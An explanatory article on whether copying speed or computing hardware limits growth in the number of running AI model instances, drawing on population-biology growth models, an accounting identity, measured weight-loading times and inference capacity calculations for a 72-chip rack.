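# What limits the growth of a population of AI instances: copying speed or computing hardware

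## Growth rates and populations of AI instances

The growth rate of a population of AI instances is the proportional rate at which the number of running copies of an AI model changes. Developers store a trained model as a file, which a computer can duplicate in minutes. The number of running copies cannot keep doubling that quickly, however. If it doubled every ten minutes, one copy would become a billion in five hours, and the supply of chips would run out long before then. Two possible limits on growth are therefore the speed at which a file copies and the speed at which the world adds computing hardware. These speeds differ by a factor of at least thousands, so a forecast based on the wrong one will be very inaccurate.

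A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. To produce output from the model, which is called inference, an operator has to load the weights onto a group of AI chips. One loaded set of weights, ready to run, is a replica. A replica reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. It can work on many tasks at once, each with its own context (the text that the model has read and written so far on that task). Each of these running streams of text is an instance.

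A company could thus have a few weight files, thousands of replicas and far more instances of one model. "Population" here means the instances, since they do the work. The population can grow without any copying of weights, because a replica with spare capacity can process another stream.

### The growth rate r

The basic equation comes from population biology. If N is the number of instances and r is their proportional growth per unit of time, then

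dN/dt = rN

and a population that starts at N₀ reaches N₀e^(rt) after a time t. To get r from observed growth, take the natural logarithm of the multiple. Peterson (1977), in *Population Growth in an Unlimited Environment (Exponential)*, gives the example of a population that goes from 50 animals to 75 in one interval: the multiple is 1.5, and r is ln 1.5, or 0.405 per interval. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by r.

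For AI hardware, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chip supply, estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The logarithm of 3.3 is 1.19, so r = 1.19 per year, and 0.693 divided by 1.19 gives 0.58 of a year, or seven months. (This does not mean growth of 119% a year. A stock that multiplies by 3.3 has grown by 230%; r is the smaller number because it compounds continuously.)

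| Growth | r per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times a year | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 3.3 times a year | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 10 times a year | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Doubling every day | 253 | 1 day |
| Doubling every ten minutes | about 36,400 | 10 minutes |

The rate for ten-minute doubling is about 30,000 times the rate for the world's AI chips.

The ecologist Pianka, in *Population Growth and Regulation*, defines r as the birth rate per head minus the death rate per head. Both rates are very high for AI instances, because an instance ends when its task ends. If the average instance lasts an hour, the death rate is 8,760 per year, and a population with an r of 1.19 per year has a birth rate of 8,761.19. Fast startup makes this turnover possible, but it has almost no effect on r as long as the chips are full.

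### Intrinsic and realised growth

Ecologists distinguish how fast a population could grow from how fast it does grow. In a 1948 paper, the Australian ecologist L. C. Birch calculated how fast a population of rice weevils, a pest of stored wheat, could grow. *The Intrinsic Rate of Natural Increase of an Insect Population* (2015), a summary with the same title as the paper, quotes Birch's definition of the intrinsic rate, which is a population's growth rate per head under stated physical conditions in an "unlimited environment", where crowding has no effect. For weevils in wheat at 29°C, Birch calculated a rate of 0.76 per week. The rate was 0.43 at 23°C and 0.12 at 33.5°C, though the weevils had all the wheat they could use. An organism's intrinsic rate therefore depends on its physical conditions.

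Birch also found that the rate depends mostly on what happens early in life. The first two weeks of egg-laying, out of about ten, accounted for 85% of it. A short wait before the first offspring increases growth more than a long reproductive life does, and an AI instance could in principle be copied almost immediately.

Realised growth is another matter. Pianka lists maximal rates from about 60 per day for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a doubling every 17 minutes, down to 0.0003 per day for humans. No bacterium keeps that up for long; a single cell would have around 10²⁶ descendants after a day. In the simplest model of the slowdown, the logistic equation, the realised rate is

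r_actual = r_max × (1 − N/K)

where r_max is the maximal rate and K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which growth stops. Counts from the field usually capture the realised rate. In stored grain, for example, insects that have bred for several generations have already competed with one another and spoiled some of their food, as *The Innate Rates of Increase in Two Common Stored Grain Insects* explains. Epoch AI's 3.3 times a year is a realised rate in this sense. It records what chipmakers sold, under whatever shortages held at the time.

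A population usually needs several inputs at once. Carl Sprengel proposed in 1840 that the input in shortest supply relative to need limits growth, a rule Justus von Liebig later popularised. For example, extra phosphorus does not help a crop that lacks nitrogen. An AI instance needs access to loaded weights, chips, electricity and funding, so by the same rule, extra copies of the weights do not help a population grow when it is short of chips.

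Liebig's law of the minimum, the rule that the scarcest input limits growth, is a simplification. Two inputs can limit growth together, and organisms adapt to relieve the tightest constraint. Chip buyers do much the same, so over several years chips, power and money might all limit growth at about the same time. Copying is unlikely to be one of these limits because it takes few resources.

### Hardware as food and hardware as body

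Birch's definition doesn't specify what an unlimited environment would contain for AI. If it contains unlimited chips, already installed and switched on, then hardware is to an instance what wheat is to a weevil. The intrinsic r then depends on how fast an operator can copy weights and start them up, and compute limits only the realised growth. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, come close to this view when they list fast, exact reproduction among the basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available". They expect that manufacturers would build more hardware as long as its output paid for it, and that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint limited it.

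Alternatively, one can treat hardware as an instance's body, so that weights without chips are no more alive than a frozen genome. Making an instance then includes getting the hardware, so the generation time includes the wait for it, and compute determines r itself. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) took this view of uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains. Uploads need no upbringing or professional training, so Hanson argued that their numbers could grow as fast as factories made brains and bodies for them, if someone could pay for them.

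Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats machine intelligences as a kind of capital that investors buy at the price of computers. The model has no delay for copying or manufacture, so investors instantly get as many new machine intelligences as the demand for labour supports. The population still grows at a finite rate, somewhat above the sum of the economy's growth rate and the rate at which computer prices fall. In Hanson's example, the economy grows at 45% a year and computer prices halve every two years. The sum is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 per year, so the population doubles in about ten months at most. It takes months to double even with instant copying because buyers will pay for only so many machines at a given price.

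The food reading and the body reading differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. Under the food reading, the population can double every ten minutes, and its carrying capacity grows with the chip stock at 1.19 per year. By the logistic equation, the population settles at a fraction 1 − 1.19/36,400 of capacity, about 0.003% below it, after which both grow at 1.19 per year. If the population could only double once a day, the gap would still be only about half a percent. The logistic equation is a crude description of a data centre, where a free chip is equally available however busy the others are, but a better description would probably change this result very little.

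Treating hardware as food is useful for short episodes when chips are idle or an operator reassigns them. A company that moves its servers from an old model to a new one starts far below the ceiling, as does a thief who loads stolen weights onto a rented cluster. For some hours or days, the speed of copying and loading can limit growth. Peterson expects exponential growth in the wild in similar cases, when a species arrives in new territory, recovers after people stop suppressing it, or starts from very low numbers after a natural crash. For forecasts over months and years, it is more useful to treat hardware as an instance's body, because this makes the scarce hardware part of the growth rate r, where a forecaster has to estimate it.

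Neither comparison is exact. An animal uses up the food it eats, whereas an instance occupies chips without using them up. Pianka recounts that 25 reindeer arrived on Saint Paul Island, off Alaska, in 1911. The herd passed 2,000 by about 1938, overgrazed the lichen and crashed, and by 1950 observers could find only eight animals. A population of instances has no obvious way to overshoot like that. When an instance ends, its hardware is free for the next one, and, as Shulman and Bostrom note, the replacement can be a fully formed mind of the newest version.

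### The accounting identity

Over longer periods, then, the number of instances depends on how many the installed hardware can support. One line of accounting covers this:

N = H × s × e / c

- **H** is the hardware stock: all the AI chips installed at a given time, weighted by performance. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the quantity of chips with the same peak computing speed as one Nvidia H100.
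- **s** is the share of the stock that runs the population in question. The remainder trains models, runs other models or stands idle.
- **e** is software efficiency: how much inference a given chip delivers for a given model, relative to a starting date at which e = 1.
- **c** is the need per instance: the hardware capacity that one instance would occupy with the software of the starting date. Larger models and longer contexts raise it.

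To estimate OpenAI's daily token volume in 2025, Epoch AI started from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assigned 44% of them, or about 480,000, to inference. Given the low utilisation of chips during inference, these could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. Epoch AI assumed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, cross-checked against usage figures, and reached a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

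The last step was to divide by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day. The result is a number of human-equivalent workers on tasks that the AI can do, not a number of instances, since one instance may do more or less than one person's work. Epoch AI estimated the divisor in two ways. Based on the speed of human thought, it estimated 240,000 tokens a day, which means OpenAI's hardware could supply about 80 million workers. Based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks of known length, it estimated 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

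A spread that wide is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know N. It matters much less for r. Taking logarithms turns the identity into a sum, and the rate of change of a logarithm is a proportional growth rate, so

r = g_H + g_s + g_e − g_c

where g_H is the proportional growth rate of the hardware stock, g_s that of the share, g_e that of software efficiency and g_c that of the need per instance. If an estimate of c is ten times too high in every year, N comes out ten times too low in every year and r is unaffected. Only a drift in the error would distort it.

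As an invented example, suppose that in one year the hardware stock grows by a factor of 3.3, the share stays constant, better software doubles the output of each chip, and a larger model raises the compute needed per instance by half. Then r = 1.19 + 0 + 0.69 − 0.41, or about 1.48 per year (the terms shown are rounded). The population multiplies by 4.4 in a year and doubles about every five and a half months.

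H and c have to be measured in the same unit. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* gave two figures for growth over a year: 2.6 times for computing capacity, which measures arithmetic speed, and 4.6 times for "agentic inference capacity", which uses an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. These are continuous growth rates of 0.96 and 1.53 per year. A forecaster who measures H by arithmetic speed has to count the difference of 0.57 as a fall in c, because each instance now takes up less of a chip's peak speed. A forecaster who measures H by the index has already included the difference in g_H and must not count it again.

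Unlike the other terms, the share s has a hard ceiling of 1. If an operator raises a model's share from 1% of the chips to 50%, the population multiplies by 50. Hardware growth at 1.19 per year would need more than three years to do the same, but the operator might make the switch in days if the weights copy and load quickly. Copying speed enters the identity by limiting how fast s can rise. Once the model has all the chips it is going to get, g_s is zero however fast the weights copy.

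## Copying a model and starting it on new chips

To add a replica, an operator has to transfer the weight file to a new server, read it from storage, load the weights into the AI chips' memory and start the inference software. The transfer can take more than an hour over a slow connection, and the other steps can take minutes without preparation. With good preparation and a fast network, the whole process can take well under a minute.

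### From the network to the chip

The transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the link. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each is 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses this size for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for links between AI servers, the transfer takes 10 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

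Inside a data centre, storage is often slower than the network. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the solid-state drives in AI servers supply 2 to 10 gigabits per second for each chip, compared with 100 to 400 for the network between servers. A server with eight chips would need 50 to 250 seconds to read 500 GB from its own drives. The link from a server's main memory to its chips runs at about 256 gigabits per second, so a file already in main memory could reach the chips in a few seconds. But main memory cannot hold every model that a cloud platform offers. When Zhang and colleagues replayed real traffic, the model was missing from main memory in 20–46% of cases.

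Measured loading times are usually much longer than the link speeds suggest. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed how long it took to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion weights in an 805 GB file, onto four chips of a recent Nvidia rack. The standard loading software took 117 seconds from disk and 67 seconds from main memory. A faster research loader took 73 and 46 seconds. The link to each chip could have carried that chip's part of the model in 1.2 seconds.

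Most of the delay occurred because the weights of a model of this kind are split into tens of thousands of separate arrays, which the software moved one at a time. When Zhu and colleagues arranged the weights as one continuous block, loading time fell to 2.1 seconds. That figure excludes about a minute of reading from disk, which a background program did while the rest of the software started.

Starting a trillion-weight model without special preparation usually takes several minutes. In *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), LMSYS, the organisation behind the inference software SGLang, reported a start time of 8.8 minutes for Ling-2.6-1T, a model of that size at 8 bits per weight. Loading the weights took about 495 seconds, or 94% of the total. LMSYS cut the loading time to 0.63 seconds with a background program that keeps the weights in chip memory. This speeds up restarting a server after a crash,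 but not starting a replica on chips that have never held the model.

### Starting the software

For small models, the software takes longer to start than the weights take to load. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, started six models of 1 to 14 billion weights on a server that had never run them. Each start took 57 to 85 seconds, of which loading the weights took only 5–11%. For a model of 7 billion weights, the total was 74.3 seconds:

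- compiling the model for the chip: 24.4 seconds
- setting up the inference engine: 17.2 seconds
- measuring how much chip memory was left for the contexts of instances: 12.6 seconds
- starting the first processes: 7.5 seconds
- loading the weights: 6.9 seconds

Recording sequences of chip operations for later replay took up most of the remaining time.

Much of this work runs on a server's ordinary processors, so faster AI chips would not speed it up much. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed the start-up of vLLM, a widely used inference program, with 22 models. Only the last two of the six start-up steps depended mainly on the AI chip. The time to load weights rose in proportion to model size, while the time to start the framework was about the same for every model.

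Loading therefore takes up more of the total as models grow. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured start-up times of around 50 seconds for models under 10 billion weights, 160 seconds at about 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. For a model of 30 billion weights, the loading stage took 58 of 107 seconds, a far larger share than Kim and colleagues found. Kim's team used smaller models and a faster loader, which probably explains much of the difference. (The loader came from *ServerlessLLM* (2024), which reported loading 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than with earlier software.)

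On a fast network, setting up the software can be the slowest part of starting a copy, even for very large models. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server can fetch a trillion weights from another server in one or two seconds. Recording the chip operations can then take several minutes, because the software has to run the model once for each of many batch sizes. Liu and colleagues made these recordings once and saved them in a form that other servers could load. For a model of 235 billion weights, this and other preparation cut initialisation from 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds.

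| Setting | Slowest step | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 GB file over a link of 1 gigabit per second | Network transfer | 67 minutes |
| Trillion-weight model, ordinary start (LMSYS) | Loading the weights | 495 seconds out of 8.8 minutes |
| Models of 1–14 billion weights, first start on a server (Kim and colleagues) | Software start-up | About 90% of 57–85 seconds |
| Very large model fetched from another server over a fast network (Liu and colleagues) | Software start-up | Up to several minutes, against 1–2 seconds for the weights |

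### Passing the weights on

If one server had to send out every copy itself, 10,000 copies would take 28 hours at 10 seconds each, or 15 months at 67 minutes each.

Every replica holds a full set of weights, so it can be the source for the next one. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes a way to copy weights directly from the chips of a running replica to those of a new one while the old one continues to serve users. This cut DeepSeek-R1's loading time from several minutes to seconds. If every replica copies its weights to one new server in each round, the number of replicas doubles each round. Starting from one replica, reaching ten thousand takes 14 rounds, or 2 minutes and 20 seconds at 10 seconds per copy.

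Relaying can be faster still if servers forward the first part of a file before they have received the rest. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of supplying eight new replicas. When all eight read from one source, they shared its outgoing link, and each received 105 GB per second, compared with 825 GB per second for a single reader. In a chain, where each replica read from the one before it, each received about 715 GB per second, and all eight had their weights after about 0.32 seconds.

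Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *λScale*, use a more elaborate schedule in which many servers exchange parts of the model at once. They divide the model into b blocks and supply N servers, including the source, in

b + ⌈log₂ N⌉ − 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each step moves one block between pairs of servers and takes 1/b of the time for a full copy. With a single block and 10,000 servers, the formula gives 14 steps, which is plain doubling. With 100 blocks it gives 113 steps, each a hundredth as long, so all 10,000 servers have the model in 1.13 times the time of one copy. Yu and colleagues tested the method on at most 12 servers. (A model of 13 billion weights reached eight of them in less than a second.) With 10,000, the network would have to let every server send and receive at full speed at the same time, which is more plausible within one data centre than between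 several.

Measurements on larger systems also show that the number of replicas has little effect on copying time. Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint Engine*, a program that replaces the weights of running replicas, updated one replica of the trillion-weight Kimi K2 on 16 chips in 14.4 seconds and 16 replicas on 256 chips in 16.0 seconds. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) sent the same model at 16 bits per weight, about 2,000 GB, from a training cluster to four replicas in 7.5 seconds. The network could have carried the weights in 1.25 seconds, but the receiving software took in one group of layers at a time to save chip memory. In both cases the inference software was already running, so starting a new replica would take longer.

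### Filling free hardware

Suppose copying a model and starting it takes 10 minutes, slightly longer than the ordinary start LMSYS measured, and there is free hardware for 10,000 replicas. Starting from one replica, the population has to double about 13.3 times (log₂ 10,000) to fill that hardware, which takes about 2.2 hours.

After that the population can grow only as hardware does, with a doubling time of about 7 months, some 30,000 times longer.

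Now suppose each copy takes a whole day. The population fills the available hardware in 13 days, and after that it still doubles about every 7 months. A year after the start, the hardware has room for about 33,000 replicas in either case, and both populations have almost filled it.

| Time per copy | Time to fill hardware for 10,000 replicas | Doubling time afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 7 months |
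| 10 minutes | 2.2 hours | 7 months |
| 67 minutes | 15 hours | 7 months |
| 1 day | 13 days | 7 months |

In general, the filling time is

T × log₂(K/N₀)

where T is the time per copy, K is the number of replicas that the hardware can hold and N₀ is the number at the start. The amount of free hardware matters little because it is inside the logarithm. With ten times as much, a population that doubles every 10 minutes needs only another 33 minutes.

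The example probably overstates the time needed to fill the servers, since it assumes that each server waits for a finished replica before it starts anything. An operator with 10,000 free servers could start the software on all of them at once and pass the weights from server to server in blocks. If the network could carry the traffic, the whole population might be running in little more than 10 minutes.

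Slow copying does reduce output early on. If each copy takes a day, the population is far below capacity for most of the first 13 days and loses the equivalent of about 12 days of full output. After that, as in the logistic example, it stays within about half a percent of capacity, and r is unchanged. Copying would limit r over the long run only if the population's doubling time from copying alone were longer than 7 months.

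### When copying speed limits growth

Copying speed limits growth when suitable hardware is free and the population can use it. Suitable hardware has enough memory for the weights and fast enough links between its chips. Hao and colleagues, for example, spread each replica of Kimi K2 over 32 chips, so 32 chips in separate, unconnected computers would be of little use. Using the hardware also requires access to it, money to run it and work for the additional instances to do.

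Cloud platforms often meet this condition for short periods. Zhang and colleagues studied a record of real traffic in which requests to one model rose fivefold within two seconds. A platform can respond by giving that model spare chips from other models, since total demand is steadier than demand for any one model. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a model of 72 billion weights would have to load in half a second to keep response times within their target. That would require 576 gigabits per second to each of its four chips, but a typical network supplies 200. Copying speed then limits the share s, though the installed chips still limit the platform's total number of instances.

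Copying speed can matter even when the number of replicas does not change. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model improves from its own attempts at tasks, the training system repeatedly sends new weights to the replicas that make the attempts. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that training stops during each transfer. By sending each chip only the weights it needs, LMSYS cut the transfer time for Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2 seconds. Shorter transfers let the same chips do more work, which is closer to a gain in software efficiency than to population growth.

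Over months and years, unused hardware may become scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity for a fixed model grows about 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens providers process has grown about 10 times a year. It expects a shortage if both trends continue, though it calls the estimates highly uncertain. In a shortage, operators would fill new chips almost as soon as they could install them, and a population of AI instances could grow faster than the hardware supply only by taking chips from other uses. If demand is weaker, some servers may sit idle for lack of buyers, and faster copying would not fill them.

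## The hardware that a running instance uses

An instance that joins a running replica uses some of the replica's memory and processing time. The amount depends mainly on how long the instance's context is and how fast it has to write.

### Reading and writing

A replica handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input, such as a question and accompanying documents. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The replica stores these in the KV cache, in the chips' memory, so that it computes them only once. In the second stage, called decode, it writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

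In prefill, the chips can process all the input tokens in parallel. They can read a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes much longer than the reading. In decode, an instance processes only one new token at a time. If it is alone on the replica, the chips must reread the weights for every token and use each weight only once per read, so they spend most of their time waiting for data. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units) usually limits decode.

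The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of an instance's KV cache as

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel parts of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, apply this to Llama-2-70B, an older open model from Meta. With 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, and a context of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB. Kimi K2.6 stores keys and values in a compressed form. By Epoch AI's figures it needs about 35,000 bytes per token, or 3.5 GB for the same context, even though it has 14 times as many weights.

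### Sharing one set of weights

Operators reduce the waiting in decode by batching: the chips read a weight once and use it for the next token of every instance on the replica. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, describes the simplest case, a model that uses all its weights for every token and has short contexts. The time to write one token for each of b instances is

time = max(pW/M, 2Wb/C)

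where W is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, M the memory bandwidth and C the number of arithmetic operations per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, which is the same for one instance as for a hundred. The second is the time for the arithmetic, two operations per weight for each instance. The terms are equal at

b* = pC/2M

Up to b*, adding an instance does not slow the others. Beyond b*, each new instance slows all the others and the cost per token stops falling, so Erdil recommends sending additional requests to another replica. Further growth therefore requires another copy of the weights and the chips to run it.

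Similarly, the memory needed per instance falls as more instances share a replica's weights. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, define the "capacity footprint" of a request as its own KV cache plus an equal share of the weights. Kimi K2.6's weights take 500 GB, and the KV cache for a context of 8,000 tokens takes 0.28 GB, so an instance running alone on a replica has a footprint of 500.28 GB. With 1,000 such instances on the replica, each has a footprint of 0.78 GB.

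The cost of output follows the same pattern, falling as a server gets busier. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, on two H100 chips. A million output tokens cost $15.25 when one request arrived per second and $0.87 when 25 did. Across six combinations of model and number format, output from a nearly idle server cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much as output from a full one.

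A new instance on a running replica can also start quickly. It has to wait for its prefill, which takes up to about five seconds in most production systems for agents, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*. A new replica of a very large model can take minutes to start.

### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated how many users one rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips could serve with Kimi K2.6. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits and has a combined memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. Each user sends 8,000 tokens of input and receives 1,000 tokens of output. For a batch of b users, the times in milliseconds are:

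| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill (8,000 tokens) | 1.0b | 0.9 + 0.0005b |
| Decode (1,000 tokens) | 0.5b | 868 + 0.5b |

The largest fixed term, 868 ms, is the time it takes to read the weights a thousand times. Decode reads them once for each output token, and each reading takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s, or 0.868 ms. The 0.5b term is the time it takes to read the KV caches. Each user has a separate cache of about 280 MB, so batching cannot reduce this time per user.

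The size of the model also determines most of the prefill arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, 32 billion out of a trillion. At two operations per weight used, processing 8,000 tokens requires 512 trillion operations, which take the rack 0.7 ms. Attention accounts for the rest of the arithmetic.

Prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, so operators run them together, with some users' prefill filling the gaps in other users' decode. The time for the whole batch is then the larger of total arithmetic and total data movement:

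time = max(1.5b, 869 + 0.5b) ms

The two are equal at about 870 users. In a batch smaller than that, the rack spends 869 ms on work that all the users share, and each additional user adds half a millisecond. In a larger batch, each additional user adds 1.5 ms, and the rack's total output stays at about 667,000 tokens per second however many users join. (For batches under about 100, the rack can skip some of the weights, so the formula overstates the time.)

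The crossover depends on the estimate of decode arithmetic, which Epoch AI gives as 0.3b in one place and 0.5b in another. With 0.3b, it would be near 1,090 users. The type of model matters much more. By Erdil's formula, a model that used all its weights for every token would reach b* at about 310 instances on this rack. Kimi K2.6 does arithmetic with only 3% of its weights for each token, which alone would raise the number to about 9,800. The arithmetic for prefill and attention lowers it to 870.

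When the input grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls from about 870 users to 130. The time to read the weights stays the same, but the arithmetic per user grows quickly, so it takes fewer users before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Each input token attends to the tokens before it, so the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input's length, and an input about three times as long needs almost ten times as much.

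### Calibration against benchmarks

Real chips fall well short of these speeds. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The uncorrected calculation overestimated measured performance by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The best fit had the chips reaching 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 ms per token. These corrections cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. (Both figures include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.)

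Without speculative decoding, the corrections also raise the crossover from about 870 users, the figure for ideal hardware, to about 4,500. The arithmetic takes 1.5b/0.65, or about 2.3b ms, and the data movement takes (869 + 0.5b)/0.3, or about 2,900 + 1.7b ms. The delay of 5 ms per token adds 5,000 ms to either, regardless of batch size, which is another reason to share it among many users. On real hardware, larger batches therefore probably remain worthwhile beyond 870 users, though each user gets slower service.

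The fit has weaknesses. It uses the same correction values for every type of chip and set-up, and the 30% for bandwidth also has to cover the time that chips spend sending data to one another, which the calculation leaves out. The largest systems in the benchmark were much smaller than a full rack. The calculation also treats each request as a single exchange in which the replica reads the whole input from scratch. This describes agents poorly, because they work through a task in many steps and keep most of their context from one step to the next.

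### Long agentic sessions

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, the model reused 119,000 tokens of stored context, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. Two other collections give similar lengths. In the 393 sessions that Quilici and colleagues published, the median input was 142,000 tokens and the median output was 444. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) covers 761 million model calls from GitHub Copilot, which totalled 95 trillion tokens, an average of about 125,000 per call.

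About 96% of the input in the *TraceLab* sessions came from the KV cache, so the replicas skipped most of the prefill, but they still had to read the stored context for every token they wrote. For Kimi K2.6, 119,000 tokens of context take up about 4.2 GB. When a rack runs 120 instances with contexts of that length, the chips read as much data from the KV caches as from the weights, and beyond that number batching saves much less.

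Epoch AI's corrected bandwidth can be used to estimate roughly how many of these instances could run at once. If each must receive at least 35 tokens per second, the minimum that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, the rack has 28.6 ms per token. After the fixed delay of 5 ms, it can read about 4.1 TB. The weights take 0.5 TB, which leaves enough for about 860 instances. With contexts of 8,000 tokens and the same minimum speed, the corrected formulas allow about 10,200. The need per instance, c in the accounting identity, is therefore about 12 times as high for the long context.

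Epoch AI's own estimates imply a larger difference, with the same chips producing about 40 times fewer output tokens when inputs are 128,000 tokens long than when they are 8,000. But that figure assumes a replica rereads all 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. For agents that reuse most of their context, a factor closer to 12 is more plausible.

### When memory runs out

Bandwidth limits how many instances can write at the same time, and memory capacity limits how many contexts a replica can hold. A single chip can run out of memory while using little of its arithmetic speed or bandwidth. *VeriCache* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-32B, whose weights take up 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The remaining space fits about 50 requests with contexts of 2,000 tokens, but only one with a context of 100,000. *FlashAccel* (2026) reports that, in a similar case, larger batches would raise output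 considerably with little added delay if they fit in memory.

The GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory. After the weights are loaded, it has room for about 3,100 contexts of 119,000 tokens, well above the 860 that can write at once. However, agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply, and their contexts take up memory while they wait. Arya and colleagues studied 691,000 sessions of a Microsoft research agent. If the system had kept each session's context in chip memory from its first call to its last, the model would have been running for only 5.6% of that time. At that rate, only about 170 of the rack's 3,100 instances would be working at any moment, and memory would limit the population long before bandwidth did.

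Operators can avoid most of this waste by deleting idle contexts and recomputing them when needed. At the busiest moment in the Microsoft data, keeping the contexts of all 11,358 live sessions would have taken an estimated 502 TB of chip memory, assuming the layout of Llama-2-70B. Kimi K2.6's layout would need about a ninth of that. When Arya and colleagues simulated deleting contexts after an idle hour, the requirement fell from 502 TB to 141 TB, and the share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.1% to 4.5%. Deleting contexts after an idle minute raised that share to 14%.

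Another option is to move idle contexts to a server's ordinary memory or its solid-state drives. This helps only if there is enough space. *LoomKV* (2026) reports that in a test with 64 live sessions, cutting this outside storage from 1,200 GB to 1,040 GB reduced useful output from 9.4 to 4.6 requests per minute, because the system discarded contexts shortly before it needed them. More outside storage did not help when the chips' own memory was full, since a context has to be in that memory while the instance runs.

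Adding chip memory can increase the capacity for context more than proportionally. Nvidia's B300 chip has 50% more memory than the B200. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight chips of each type, the B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of context and the B200 server for 22 million. The weights take up the same space on both, so all the additional memory can go to contexts. Chip memory already held 91% of the input on the B300 server with 384 sessions, but only 73% on the B200 server with about half as many.

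An agent also uses hardware other than AI chips. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications, some of which ran programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on an ordinary computer. The sandboxes used up to 28 GB of memory per session. In five of the ten applications, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. For these applications, ordinary servers might limit the population even when AI chips are available.

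Pauses also make it harder to count instances. At 5.6% activity, there are 18 times as many live sessions as running instances. One session can also contain several instances. Of the sessions that Quilici and colleagues published, 44% started subagents (helpers with their own contexts), with a median of four. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* defines "concurrency" in its agent benchmark as the number of live sessions together with all their subagents, so its figures are not counts of instances in the sense used in this article's accounting identity.

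### Many slow instances or fewer fast ones

An operator can also change the number of instances on a rack by changing how fast each one runs. The formulas for Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input give the following speeds, without speculative decoding:

| Instances on the rack | Tokens per second each, ideal hardware | Rack total, ideal hardware | Tokens per second each, corrected | Rack total, corrected |
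| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 870 | 767 | 667,000 | 107 | 93,000 |
| 4,500 | 148 | 667,000 | 65 | 292,000 |
| 10,200 | 65 | 667,000 | 35 | 357,000 |

On ideal hardware, doubling the number of instances beyond 870 halves the speed of each, so the rack's total output stays the same. With the corrections, a larger batch still raises total output. Going from 870 to 10,200 instances cuts the speed of each to a third but nearly quadruples the rack's output. Dividing Epoch AI's full estimate of 400,000 tokens per second by 35 gives a similar maximum of about 11,400 instances.

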